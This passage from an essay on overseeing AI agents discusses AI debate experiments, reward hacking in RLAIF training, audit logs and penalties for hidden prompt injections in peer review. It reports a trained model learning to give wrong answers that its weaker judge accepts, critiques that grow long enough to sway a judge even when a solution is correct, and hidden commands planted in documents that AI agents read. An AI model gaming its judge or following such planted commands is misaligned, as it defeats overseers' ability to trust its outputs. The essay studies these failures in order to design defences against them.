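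Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a large improvement, though random guessing would have given 50%. Hearing a single advocate made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of a model deliberated, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse panels, they switched more often when they were wrong.

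Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the truth's advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that this advantage was smaller when the persuaders were language models rather than people, and suggested that the advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. The confirmed quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment may have helped, since a judge could rely on them however well the other side argued.

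Both debaters in the short-story experiment also had the full text. But if only the factory had taken readings, a critic working for the residents would have no contrary figures to quote.

### Shorter arguments and fuller records

Agencies might limit the length of submissions because officials have too little time to read them. An AI agent needs that protection less, but length can also sway its judgment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model increasingly produced wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training the model to criticise solutions as well kept the judge reliable for much longer. In early runs, however, the critiques kept getting longer and convinced the judge almost every time, even when the solution was correct.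 Limits of 150 words or fewer solved this, but they sometimes left too little room to explain a real flaw.

The residents could limit the factory's explanation to two pages but accept any number of readings in a fixed format. They would also need a list of required readings, or the factory could use the page limit as an excuse to leave out the worst ones.

Open records can be more complete for AI agents than for officials. An official can't list every conversation that shaped a decision, but software can store every document an agent read, the text it extracted, its instructions, the model version and each answer. The log should contain copies of web pages as well as links. Anyone who doubts a verdict can then rerun the agent several times with and without a suspicious passage.

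A log helps only if someone examines it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect. A second agent could read them, but it would also be exposed to any hidden commands they contain. It therefore makes sense to give the log to someone with a reason to look for faults, such as an environmental group or the factory's competitor. The residents should still keep their exact instructions private until after the verdict.

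### Whom to punish

An AI agent can't pay a fine and isn't deterred by one. Kolt argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to see what agents do and rules about who is liable for harm. Developers can reward and penalise models during training, but a model may learn to give wrong answers that its judge accepts, as in the mathematics experiment.

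Penalties can still deter the monitored party, but they have to be larger when detection is rare. In the October 2026 test of AI peer review, Sakana's system detected hidden instructions in eight of 50 papers, or 16%. Suppose an author who cheats gains a publication if undetected and is penalized otherwise. At that detection rate, the penalty must be more than 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25 times as large as the gain for cheating to lose on average. If the system detected half of the attempts, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough. This assumes that every undetected attempt succeeds, so a smaller penalty would be enough if the model resisted some of them.

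Hidden commands are relatively easy to punish because the text is in the file. Slanted wording is much harder to define, and a rule against it could also punish honest explanations. To address selective reporting, a regulator can specify which readings the factory must report and penalise it for leaving any out. The US road safety regulator penalised Honda for failing to report deaths and injuries.

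The residents' contract with the agent's supplier could also require a refund if the agent misses more than an agreed share of planted breaches. It should limit false alarms too, because otherwise the supplier could pass the test with an agent that reports a breach every quarter.
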